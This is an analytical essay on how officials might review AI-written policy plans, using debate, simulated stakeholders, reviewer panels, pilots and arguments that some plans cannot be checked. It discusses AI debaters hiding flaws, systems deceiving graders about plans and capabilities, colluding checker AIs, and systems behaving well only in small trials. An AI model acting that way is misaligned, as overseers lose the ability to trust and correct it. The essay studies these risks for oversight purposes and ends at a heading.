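Debaters can find the disputed step in a calculation by repeated halving. Suppose a plan forecasts the cost of a railway month by month for 40 years, or 480 steps. The system defending the forecast states the total after 480 months and after 240. If the critic disputes the final total, it picks the half where it claims the error lies. The defender then gives a figure for the middle of that half, and the process repeats. Nine halvings reduce the dispute to one month, which the judge can check with a calculator.

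Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to describe how far this could go. They replace the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q.

- If H answers the question alone, it can solve the problems in the class called P.
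- If an AI system supplies evidence x and H only checks it, the class is NP.
- If a critic can reply with y, the defender is right when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, meaning that some x convinces H whatever y the critic chooses.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

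They call this an analogy because it assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets a simple step wrong. They proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system that loses whenever it lies should learn to be honest, and could later answer questions without a debate. A ministry could instead hold debates about each plan it receives, but it would then rely on the debaters to find the plan's real weaknesses during each debate.

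### Debating the rail freight plan

The official with the four-hundred-page rail freight proposal could use debate to review it. One AI system would defend the plan, another would criticise it, and the official would judge. Under the plan, freight trains would pay less to use the track at night. Its forecast is that 12% of long-distance lorry freight will move to rail within ten years.

The critic argues that there is no room for the extra trains. The defender replies that the timetable has 40 free slots every night. The critic answers that engineers close a junction near the port for repairs on four nights a week, which the timetable doesn't show. The official asks for the maintenance schedule and finds that the critic is right. In ten minutes, the official has found a serious flaw without reading the plan. Debate may also help reveal omissions, which are easy to miss when reading, because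 the critic can win by pointing one out.

The ministry corrects the plan and holds another debate. This time the critic argues that companies won't switch from lorries to trains. The defender cites two earlier cuts in rail charges, after which freight did move to rail. The critic replies that lorry drivers were scarce in those years, and that haulage firms would now cut their own prices to keep their customers. Both systems accept the data about the past but disagree about what haulage firms will charge in 2031, and the official can't settle that by asking for a document.

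The debate has stalled on a forecast. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance and showing that it is justified. That would help here because the official would learn that the 12% depends on a guess about haulage prices. But the method is useless if "nobody can know" wins every debate. Irving and colleagues point out that people would notice if that happened, but might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and did not.

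Forecasts also make it easier to mislead the judge. A dishonest defender could choose a high but plausible figure for rail growth in each of ten years. If each figure has a one in three chance of being reached, and the years are independent, the chance of reaching all ten is about one in 59,000, even though no single figure looks wrong. The critic can present a lower forecast that is also plausible, but a dishonest critic could answer a fair forecast the same way. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

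Finally, the critic objects that the plan closes three small freight terminals in the north. The systems agree on how many jobs would be lost there and gained elsewhere. The only question left is whether the gain justifies the loss, and that is a question of values. Irving and colleagues wondered whether debate could move judges away from mistaken moral views, and suggested experiments to find out. The official should probably stop the debate here and give the minister the agreed facts. Otherwise the more persuasive system would win, and the result might look like a technical finding that the terminals should close.

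### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail on questions of fact. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests from 2020 in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated argument problem*.

They illustrate it with a very large number that everyone knows is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above X, and is therefore prime. An honest opponent knows that one of the two claims must be false but cannot reliably say which, because nobody knows where the factors lie. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to spot, because each step looked like something an honest debater would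 say, and the dishonest debater did not know which steps were false either.

Suppose the case for a plan has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find it 5% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, a defender who says the argument is sound and a critic who says there is a mistake somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic were lying. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments of either kind.

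*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changes the rules to deal with this. Under its rules, an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For the rail freight plan, this might mean preparing thousands of pages of explanation in case the critic asks about any of it.

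*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. The defender, called the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way, until they reach something a person can judge. The prover scores points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and more points when that error is larger.

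Suppose a prover makes an argument that rests on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator checking it knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't tell which of these estimates is badly wrong, so it gains very little. An honest prover that knows all ten claims are true can prove that 90% is too low. Not knowing where the flaw is therefore hurts the prover rather than the estimator.

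The proof that honest provers can win requires their arguments to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. A lower ρ therefore means a more stable argument. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning this would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A plan that works only if 20 conditions all hold has a ρ of 20, so a 1% chance of error in each could mean a 20% chance that the plan fails. Plans with backups and several independent sources of evidence should therefore be easier to defend.

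The method rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Governments should usually prefer this to accepting bad plans, but it could do harm in an emergency, when doing nothing is also dangerous. The guarantee also requires the prover to know the answers to its own smaller claims, which rules out claims about haulage prices in 2031. The proof allows the estimator an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of claims it considers at once, so the debate has to proceed a few claims at a time. The work is theoretical, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original version's main theorem. Experiments on simpler forms of debate have shown some benefit on standard test questions.

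### Simulated stakeholders

A simpler method is to have an AI system play the people a plan would affect. The American research institute RAND describes its small pilot of this method in *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The researchers gave a language model policy objectives, resource limits and descriptions of virtual stakeholders. The model wrote a proposal, and the virtual stakeholders assessed it against their main concerns and suggested changes. The model accepted the suggestions that improved overall satisfaction, revised the proposal and sent it back to the stakeholders for another assessment.

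The researchers borrowed this loop from operations research, where *metaheuristics* are procedures that search for better solutions through repeated small improvements. They tried it on a strategy for reducing violent crime. The result was much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than what the model produced when simply asked for one. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) describes the output as approximately optimised for the objectives, stakeholders and resources the researchers specified.

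The comparison shows that repeated criticism can improve a draft, but not that the resulting strategy would reduce crime. RAND says the drafts are suitable only for starting a discussion among people. The loop improves a draft on the points that the simulated stakeholders raise. If nobody includes a landlord or a probation officer, their objections will probably be missing. Even a simulated probation officer's objections may leave out local facts, such as half the posts in the local office being vacant. Officials could use the method to find obvious objections early, then take the draft to real probation officers.

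### How much three reviewers add

Several AI reviewers will catch more flaws than one only if they miss different flaws. Suppose three systems each miss 30% of the flaws in a plan, and people investigate every flaw that any of them reports. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the flaws on average. If the systems are identical and always miss the same flaws, the three together will still miss 30%, as many as one would alone.

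Real systems probably fall somewhere between sharing all their misses and missing flaws independently. In a simple model, the three reviewers behave as one system for a share ρ of the flaws and independently for the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is then ρ, and together they miss 0.3ρ + 0.027(1 − ρ) of all flaws. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent reviewers, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number.

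| Correlation between misses | Effective number of reviewers | Flaws that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.7% |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 8.4% |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30% |

The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI systems judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so choosing different suppliers helped little.

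Larger panels have a similar problem, because their members share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed on the main set of questions, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they all agreed. Cleverer ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

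Models may resemble one another because they have similar designs and training, and learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that those from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the same study, models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked mistakes as correct when they had made the same mistakes themselves. An AI reviewer could likewise miss a flaw in a plan because it would have made the same mistake.

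The training explanation is uncertain. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes the problem to training on human preferences and finds that ten copies of one model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training of a related kind, the models' errors became slightly less correlated. The size of the problem is also uncertain. Difficult questions mislead everyone, so some agreement is expected anyway, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically with this assumed baseline. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on their main set of questions.

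AI reviewers may make similar errors when they check forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this comes from the way Spiro measured errors. If an event with a 20% chance happens, sensible forecasters working independently will all have given it a low probability, so their errors will be correlated. But all three models also tended to overestimate how likely events were. If AI reviewers share this tendency, adding more of them to the debate about the rail freight plan will not correct a forecast that overestimates how much freight will move to trains.

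Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, are more hopeful about teams of AI systems. They argue that diverse groups explore more ideas and are slower to settle on a wrong one. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and the correct explanation, bacterial infection, survived because a few people kept working on it. The argument is about discovering ideas rather than reviewing plans, but a reviewer that pursues an unpopular objection could be just as valuable. The team would need systems that think differently from one another, and similar models from different companies may not.

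Adding weaker models might help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open ones shared few errors, and that combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right slightly less often (91.5% of the time) than the three leading models from different companies (93.3%). In a plan review, unlike in a vote, one valid objection is enough, so a weak reviewer may be worth having if it misses different errors from the others. It will also raise false alarms. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of a plan's sound claims, people will have to investigate 27% of them.

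Before relying on such a panel, a government should measure how often its members miss the same flaws. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A ministry could build this set from old plans whose faults are now known, and insert errors such as invented references or reliance on power stations that have closed. It would have far fewer examples for ceasefire plans, because people may disagree even years later about which were mistakes.

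## The view that governments should limit what an unproven plan can do

Governments have always acted on strategies that nobody could verify. When a country raises its school leaving age or breaks up a state monopoly, ministers have forecasts and arguments but no proof. The public is protected mostly afterwards, when parliament can refuse more money, a court can stop the measure and the next government can repeal it. Supporters of this view would treat AI-generated plans the same way. They would still check for errors such as invented references or reliance on power stations that have closed, but they would put most of their effort into limiting the damage a bad plan can do before somebody ends it.

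This approach is most attractive for plans that no official could have written. Doctors can test whether a drug works without knowing how, by giving it to some patients and not others. A ministry can learn about a plan in a similar way. The debate about the rail freight plan stalled over what haulage firms would charge in 2031. If the ministry cut the night charge on one line for a year, it would at least see how those firms first responded.

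### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI does good or harm when somebody uses it, and that organisations can decide how much to entrust to it. They expect that an AI system will have to be shown to work in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

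They recommend that policymakers pursue *resilience*, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They prefer this to risk analysis and precaution because they think people can rarely identify AI's risks before using it. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would also make AI widely available for defence, although they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

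Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". It gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Kokotajlo's technical predictions were very accurate, but the predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it is relevant because most policy plans also depend on predicting how people will behave.

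Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms to them. For example, they note that sceptics often say clinical trials will still take years even though AI may speed up drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how to make drug testing faster.

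None of these works discusses how to review a plan written by AI, so any lesson for plan review is an inference. The most useful lesson may be one from the drug example, that a ministry receiving many AI-generated plans should get better at trying them out. If it needs three years to arrange a pilot, it should try to shorten that time.

### Putting limits on a plan

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a person can usefully approve every decision an AI system makes. The person either approves decisions without really looking or reviews them carefully and loses ground to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it passes a safety threshold, and *least privilege*, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. A ministry could limit a plan similarly, for example by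 setting its payment system to block any spending above the trial's budget.

A pilot needs a comparison group, since employment may rise in the districts that try a reform only because the economy has improved everywhere. The ministry should also choose the districts at random, because otherwise it may pick those with the most enthusiastic managers.

A pilot limits harm only if somebody examines its results and can end it. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how government AI in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia grew from small pilots into public infrastructure within about five years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across all these regions in a decade. Their organisation audited a model that scored 3.9 million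 children for a child-welfare service and found that it mainly detected poverty. The audit report, delivered in March 2020, has never been published.

Officials should therefore decide before a pilot starts what would make them stop it. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers that automatically suspend the use of an AI system when certain incidents occur, and reviews every three or six months that include near misses. Xavier has not tested this framework. The reasoning also applies to plans, because an official who has publicly backed a pilot will be tempted to extend it rather than stop it.

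A stopping rule should also set how often officials will check the results. Statisticians often treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If officials check five times at even intervals and act on any difference that passes this test, a plan with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.6% at each check brings the overall figure back to about 5%.

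The order of steps also matters. A ministry can suspend an old rule before repealing it, or run the old computer system alongside the new one for a year. It can also publish the plan and the trial design for comment, so that people who know the local offices can point out problems before the trial starts.

Courts can enforce limits, but often late. Police in Buenos Aires could legally use a facial recognition system only to search for people on a list of fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that after two civil-society organisations challenged the system, court-ordered examinations in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A court ruled the system unconstitutional, but the searches had already happened. A technical limit that rejected any name not on the list would have prevented them.

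Finally, a named official should answer for the outcome. Xavier argues that governments cannot pass public responsibility on to suppliers. The official can fairly answer for how many people the trial exposed and how quickly it stopped once the trigger was met, but it would be unfair to blame them for failing to foresee the effects of a plan that nobody fully understood.

### Trying a benefit reform in 20 districts

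All the figures in this example are invented. An AI-generated plan would let people on unemployment benefit keep more of it when they find part-time work. The country has 400 districts with about 1,000 claimants each, and 40% of claimants are in work six months after their claim begins. The plan predicts a rise to 46%. It would cost €400 more per claimant, which the ministry considers worthwhile if the rate rises by at least two percentage points.

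The ministry proposes to try the reform in 20 districts chosen at random. A failure there would affect 20,000 people and cost €8 million, compared with 400,000 people and €160 million if the ministry introduced the reform everywhere. Before the trial begins, the director responsible signs a rule that ends the trial if errors stop payments to more than 50 people in any month.

With 20,000 people in the trial, a precise result may seem certain. But one factory closure can put hundreds of people in a district out of work, so the precision depends mainly on the number of districts. Suppose employment rates vary between districts with a standard deviation of five points. The standard error, which measures the typical error in the estimated effect, is then

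5 × √(1/20 + 1/380) = 1.15 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the trial needs the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 3.2 points. That is too large, because the ministry wants to detect an effect of two points. It can do better by using each district's employment rate from the previous year to predict this year's. If that reduces the unexplained variation from five points to three, the trial can usually detect an effect of 1.9 points. The ministry compares three sizes of trial:

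| Trial districts | Claimants | Extra cost | Smallest effect usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | €4 million | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 20,000 | €8 million | 1.9 points |
| 40 | 40,000 | €16 million | 1.4 points |

Ten districts are too few, and 40 would expose twice as many people as 20 to detect effects too small to justify the reform. Suppose the ministry uses 20 districts and finds a rise of four points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 5.3. The reform looks worthwhile, but the AI system's forecast of six points was too high. Reviewers should keep that in mind when they read its other forecasts.

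The trial could easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a software fault occasionally cancels someone's whole benefit, but affects none of the 20,000 people in the trial. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, which would mean 60 people across the country. The trial may also miss harms that occur only in certain places. If eight of the 400 districts are islands with seasonal work, there is a 66% chance that a random draw of 20 districts will include none of them. The ministry can fix this by making sure it includes at least one island. But it can't find out in six months whether people will still be in work after five years.

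### Effects that appear only at full scale

Some of the claimants who found part-time work may have taken jobs that other people would otherwise have got. If those people were not claiming benefit, the trial's results would not include their losses. Once the reform applied everywhere, more claimants would compete for the same jobs, and much of the four-point gain might disappear. Employers might also offer lower wages because the benefit makes up the difference.

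The ministry can use the trial to look for some of this. It could offer the reform to every claimant in ten of the districts and to half the claimants in the other ten. If the claimants who did not get the offer found less work than similar people in districts outside the trial, the reform was probably taking jobs from them. Ten districts give only a rough estimate, so the ministry should also expand the reform in stages, perhaps to 80 districts and then 200, and measure again each time. This is the best reply to the objection, but it is incomplete because a change in national wages may become visible only when most districts have joined, and by then hundreds of thousands of people may depend on the payment.

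If an AI system also runs the reform, for example by deciding claims, it might behave well in a small trial but badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers and users should address during development and throughout use. On their view, a successful pilot would not be a reason to stop monitoring.

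### Splitting foreign policy into tasks

Governments cannot run a comparison group for a ceasefire. Pozniak and Sania point out that states can't rely on testing an unfinished product on the public during a crisis or a delicate negotiation. Their alternative, splitting the work into bounded tasks, has five stages, and responsibility returns to an accountable person at each point:

| Stage | What the AI system produces | What reviewers score |
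|---|---|---|
| Research | A map of the parties, their interests and their constraints | Coverage, sources, omissions, and whether it marks uncertainty |
| Analyse | A risk assessment that looks for signs of escalation | Accuracy of its probabilities, false alarms, resistance to deception, and whether caveats survive |
| Strategise | A menu of policy options | Trade-offs, legality, less escalatory alternatives, and critics' objections |
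| Execute | Notes on draft language, flagging unclear clauses and obligations | Accuracy of citations, handling of ambiguity, tracking of obligations, and when it calls for human review |
| Monitor | A report on whether the parties are keeping an agreement | Sources, consistency over time, handling of conflicting evidence, and when it calls for human review |

Researchers would write a *task card* for each type of task. A card for detecting escalation would describe the scenario, the available signals, how those signals might mislead, and when the system should be uncertain. The scoring rules would separate what reviewers can check directly from what needs expert judgement and what nobody can resolve. Pozniak and Sania would also compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, since an AI system that scores well alone may still make a team of diplomats perform worse.

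The proposal is to test how well AI systems do such tasks. Using the same stages to review a particular plan is an inference, but a fairly natural one. Suppose an AI-generated ceasefire plan would withdraw troops from a valley in return for prisoner releases. Reviewers can check whether the plan has missed an armed group in the valley, whether the terms are lawful, and whether "withdrawal" means the same thing in both languages. They can also ask for an option that keeps some troops in place. These checks would not show whether the other side will keep its word, but reviewers could find serious faults before anyone signs.

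### Decisions that cannot start small

Some actions, such as a blockade, can't be tested on a small scale to see how the other side reacts. Others look reversible but aren't. A government can withdraw a threat, but its rivals will remember that it backed down. Pozniak and Sania also note that states are unwilling to admit error, so leaders may refuse to reverse a step even when they legally could.

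Supporters of this view can reply that most strategies contain many smaller decisions, and that governments can often put the irreversible ones last. Sanctions can expire after 90 days unless ministers renew them. Troops can withdraw from one village before they withdraw from the whole valley. Some actions, such as a first strike, remain irreversible, and to be consistent, supporters would have to require far more evidence for them or refuse them. Governments would then sometimes reject a good plan, and refusing to act can also have irreversible consequences.

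Emergencies leave little time for any of these steps. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players including former federal officials acted as American policymakers. They faced a fictional Chinese campaign that exploited anger about AI and then turned to attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to agree on who was responsible and how to respond in time for the decision to matter. RAND recommends writing playbooks for such incidents in advance. Short games cannot show how a real government would perform. Preparation is still probably the best approach, although it won't help much in a crisis that nobody imagined. Before an emergency, officials can test a set of limited responses, agree who may order each one, and make any emergency power expire within days.

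In cyber defence, even a prepared official may be too slow. The time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack using it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours, according to *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine by an Estonian group from government, business and universities. The doctrine concludes that defence at human speed is no longer enough. It also calls on countries to decide which services must not fail, and to make attacks "non-decisive" rather than try to prevent them all. A government could apply the same idea to its own plans. For instance, it could let an automated system disconnect infected computers, but only those that are not part of essential services.

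### Rivals who move faster

A country that tests its plans in stages may lose to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, among companies, caution and success often go together. They compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo was the most careful and became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. Four companies are a small sample. The example also depends on a regulator that could revoke a licence, and states have no such regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reply does not cover the rivals that worry governments most.

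*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) extends the argument to countries. Jackson measures success by net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, and draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex technological systems. If AI accidents keep happening, a country that is well prepared for them could overtake one that developed AI faster, and small advantages could grow over time. Jackson's four scenarios illustrate this possibility but do not show how likely it is.

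The argument is more convincing for benefit reforms than for war. A country that moves slowly on welfare can learn from a neighbour that rushed into a bad policy and may spend years repairing it. In a war, a country that waits may lose its air force in the first week and have no chance to benefit from its patience. Governments would have to test military plans beforehand in exercises, against only a simulated opponent.

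### Measures that are harmful together

Several measures can pass separate trials and still do harm together. Suppose a claimant earns an extra €100. The benefit reform takes back €55 of it, a new housing rule takes €30 and a change to childcare support takes €25. Each deduction alone would leave the claimant better off, but together they take €110, so the claimant loses €10 by earning more.

The ministry can test combinations as well as single measures. Three measures make eight combinations, including the one with no changes, so 400 districts would allow 50 for each. But ten measures make 1,024 combinations, more than there are districts. The best solution is to test the complete package in a few districts as well as its parts, and to make one official responsible for how the measures fit together. Simulations can help the ministry choose which combinations to test, because the deductions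 in this example are easy to add up once somebody thinks to do it.

Foreign policy is harder because a government cannot try the complete package anywhere. Pozniak and Sania observe that the order of concessions and the gradual building of trust often matter as much as the final agreement. Reviewers could approve every option and clause of the ceasefire plan and still miss that it gives up the valley before the prisoners come home. An experienced diplomat would probably notice that. But if the plan involved 30 linked concessions among six governments, the person putting the parts back together might not be able to tell whether the order was safe.

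## The view that some AI plans cannot be checked

Suppose the six governments with 30 concessions to arrange receive a peace plan from an AI system far more capable than any diplomat. Under the plan, one government would lower its tariff on fertiliser, another would move a radar station four kilometres inland, and a third would have its foreign minister give a certain speech in a certain town. Every step is lawful and cheap. According to the plan, the war will end within a month, but nobody in the six governments can tell why these steps would end it. Some people think no public body, however well staffed, could safely approve such a plan.

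Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the research institute MIRI, argued that people cannot check some AI plans in his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The essay is mainly about whether such systems would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky expects if nothing changes. The plans it discusses are therefore extreme. He calls them pivotal acts, meaning single actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. But his reasons for thinking that people cannot check these plans would also apply to a peace plan written by a capable enough AI.

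### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spreads the argument over several points of the list. Put in order, they come to this:

1. The plan works through facts that the reviewer does not know.
2. The plan's author can shape what the reviewer sees.
3. The first full test of the plan is the real event.
4. Therefore, the reviewer cannot establish beforehand that the plan is safe.

Yudkowsky illustrates the hidden facts with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied its complete design without understanding why cold air comes out, because it relies on physical laws they did not know. Readers will face a similar problem whenever a plan is beyond them. The governments want the peace plan because they could not write it themselves. Part of the reason they could not is that the system has worked out something they missed, perhaps that the fertiliser tariff affects how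 a militia pays its soldiers.

This premise holds even if the author is honest, but an honest author could also teach the reviewer the facts behind the plan. A thirteenth-century builder, for example, knew that wet skin feels cold as it dries, and a patient teacher could have started there. The premise therefore has to mean that the reviewer cannot learn the facts in the time available. That is plausible for a plan that depends on thousands of small facts about six countries, but less so for one that depends on a single surprising fact.

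In its strong form, the premise that an AI can shape what the reviewer sees assumes that the AI has bad intentions. Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its own situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, including about how capable it is. The milder form assumes only that people who grade AI outputs make systematic errors, which a system trained to earn high grades will learn to exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system could write 1,000 peace plans that would convince a panel of diplomats, and only ten would work. If its training rewarded only convincing the panel, a convincing plan might have a 1% chance of working. A better panel would accept fewer bad plans. The same reasoning would count against human consultants, who earn their fees by convincing clients but still sometimes give good advice.

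The six governments cannot try the plan on a smaller war first, whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky puts more weight on this problem than on anything else in the essay. He thinks researchers could work out how to make powerful AI safe in a hundred years if they could retry after every failure, but he argues that they will have to succeed the first time a failure could kill everyone. A failed peace plan would be less final, but the governments could not get back to the situation they were in before they moved the radar station.

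The premises together do not quite establish the conclusion. Patients who cannot check a surgeon's reasoning still let the surgeon operate, because they have grounds for trust. An honest AI system with a long record of accurate forecasts might deserve similar trust. The argument therefore also needs the claim that reviewers cannot tell an honest system from a dishonest one. Yudkowsky's point about deception supports this claim, since a dishonest system that was waiting to deceive reviewers about an important plan would also build up a good record.

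### Writing a plan and checking it

John Wentworth, who works on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), disputes the common belief that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. The belief comes largely from problems such as equations and passwords, where anyone can test an answer. These problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop, a result that goes back to Alan Turing.

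A defender of checking can reply that reviewers don't have to judge every possible program. They can accept only programs that obviously stop, and a ministry can likewise accept only plans that are obviously safe. This works well if the author is honest, but a dishonest author might write a plan that looks obviously safe and isn't. The defender can then propose an AI critic to point out flaws, as in debate, but confirming those flaws doesn't show that no serious ones remain.

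In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, is about how easy it is to check solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) supports Wentworth's view in the case of software. It argues that AI systems can now easily write complex programs, and that checking those programs reliably has become the harder problem. Any automatic check measures only a stand-in for what people want.

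### Dividing the work

Drexler's open agency model would have some AI systems write plans and others criticize them. In July 2022, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected to a related idea of Drexler's, in which separate AI services each handle a part of a large problem. Soares expected that either no service would have the kind of intelligence the problem needs, and they would achieve little, or one would have it, and the whole safety problem would reappear inside that service.

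In the peace plan, modest systems could map the armed groups, check the treaties and draft the minister's speech. But some system would still have to work out that these particular steps would end the war, and nobody can check that conclusion. Soares also expected undivided systems to become dangerous before divided ones had achieved enough to prevent the danger. He wrote both sides of this exchange, with an "Imaginary Eric" speaking for Drexler, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals he discussed.

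The objection has less force against the open agency model, which allows its parts to be very capable. The model only needs critics that do not side with the planner against the people using them. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks a design by an AI that secretly wants to make staples. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. This works only if the checker can verify the commitment, perhaps by reasoning about the designer's code, and Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligence would not be enough to do that.

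In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that early systems will be too messy to reason about one another's code in this way. He adds that developers need not rely on a critic's goals, because they can keep training and searching until they have a critic that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. This seems a good answer for the next few generations of AI critics. But it depends on people being able to tell which objections are compelling, so it does not show that the method would still work for a plan like the one with the radar station.

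### What experts can judge

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence or being able to follow it. They can rely instead on what they know about the expert, such as their training, honesty and reputation among colleagues. A health minister who cannot follow an epidemiologist's model can already ask other epidemiologists about it. But if an AI system knows more about ending wars than anyone alive, it has no human peers for a minister to ask, and other AI systems may share its errors.

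The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability only to discuss that work competently with those who do it. Rost uses the distinction to argue that AI regulators depend on interactional expertise, which starts to run out as the systems become more capable. This is probably because people acquire it by spending years talking to practitioners. If only an AI system uses a method, reviewers have no community of practitioners to learn from and may not even know which questions to ask.

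More disclosure would not solve this, because reviewers might receive every document and log and still not understand why the peace plan should work. By contrast, a bank supervisor who obtains hidden figures can usually make sense of them. Rost contrasts AI with nuclear safeguards, where inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect. Tests can show that an AI system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

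Rost's evidence for a general pattern is thin. He compared five arrangements for governing AI, and the AI companies' voluntary commitments had the most problems. These commitments cover the most capable systems, but they also have the weakest rules, and Rost acknowledges that he cannot tell from his sample which of the two explains the problems.

Under his framework, governments would also owe the people bound by the peace plan a justification those people could reasonably accept, even if the plan were certain to work. "The system predicts that it will work" might satisfy some citizens in wartime, but it gives the others no reasons they could examine or dispute.

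### The replies of Christiano and Leike

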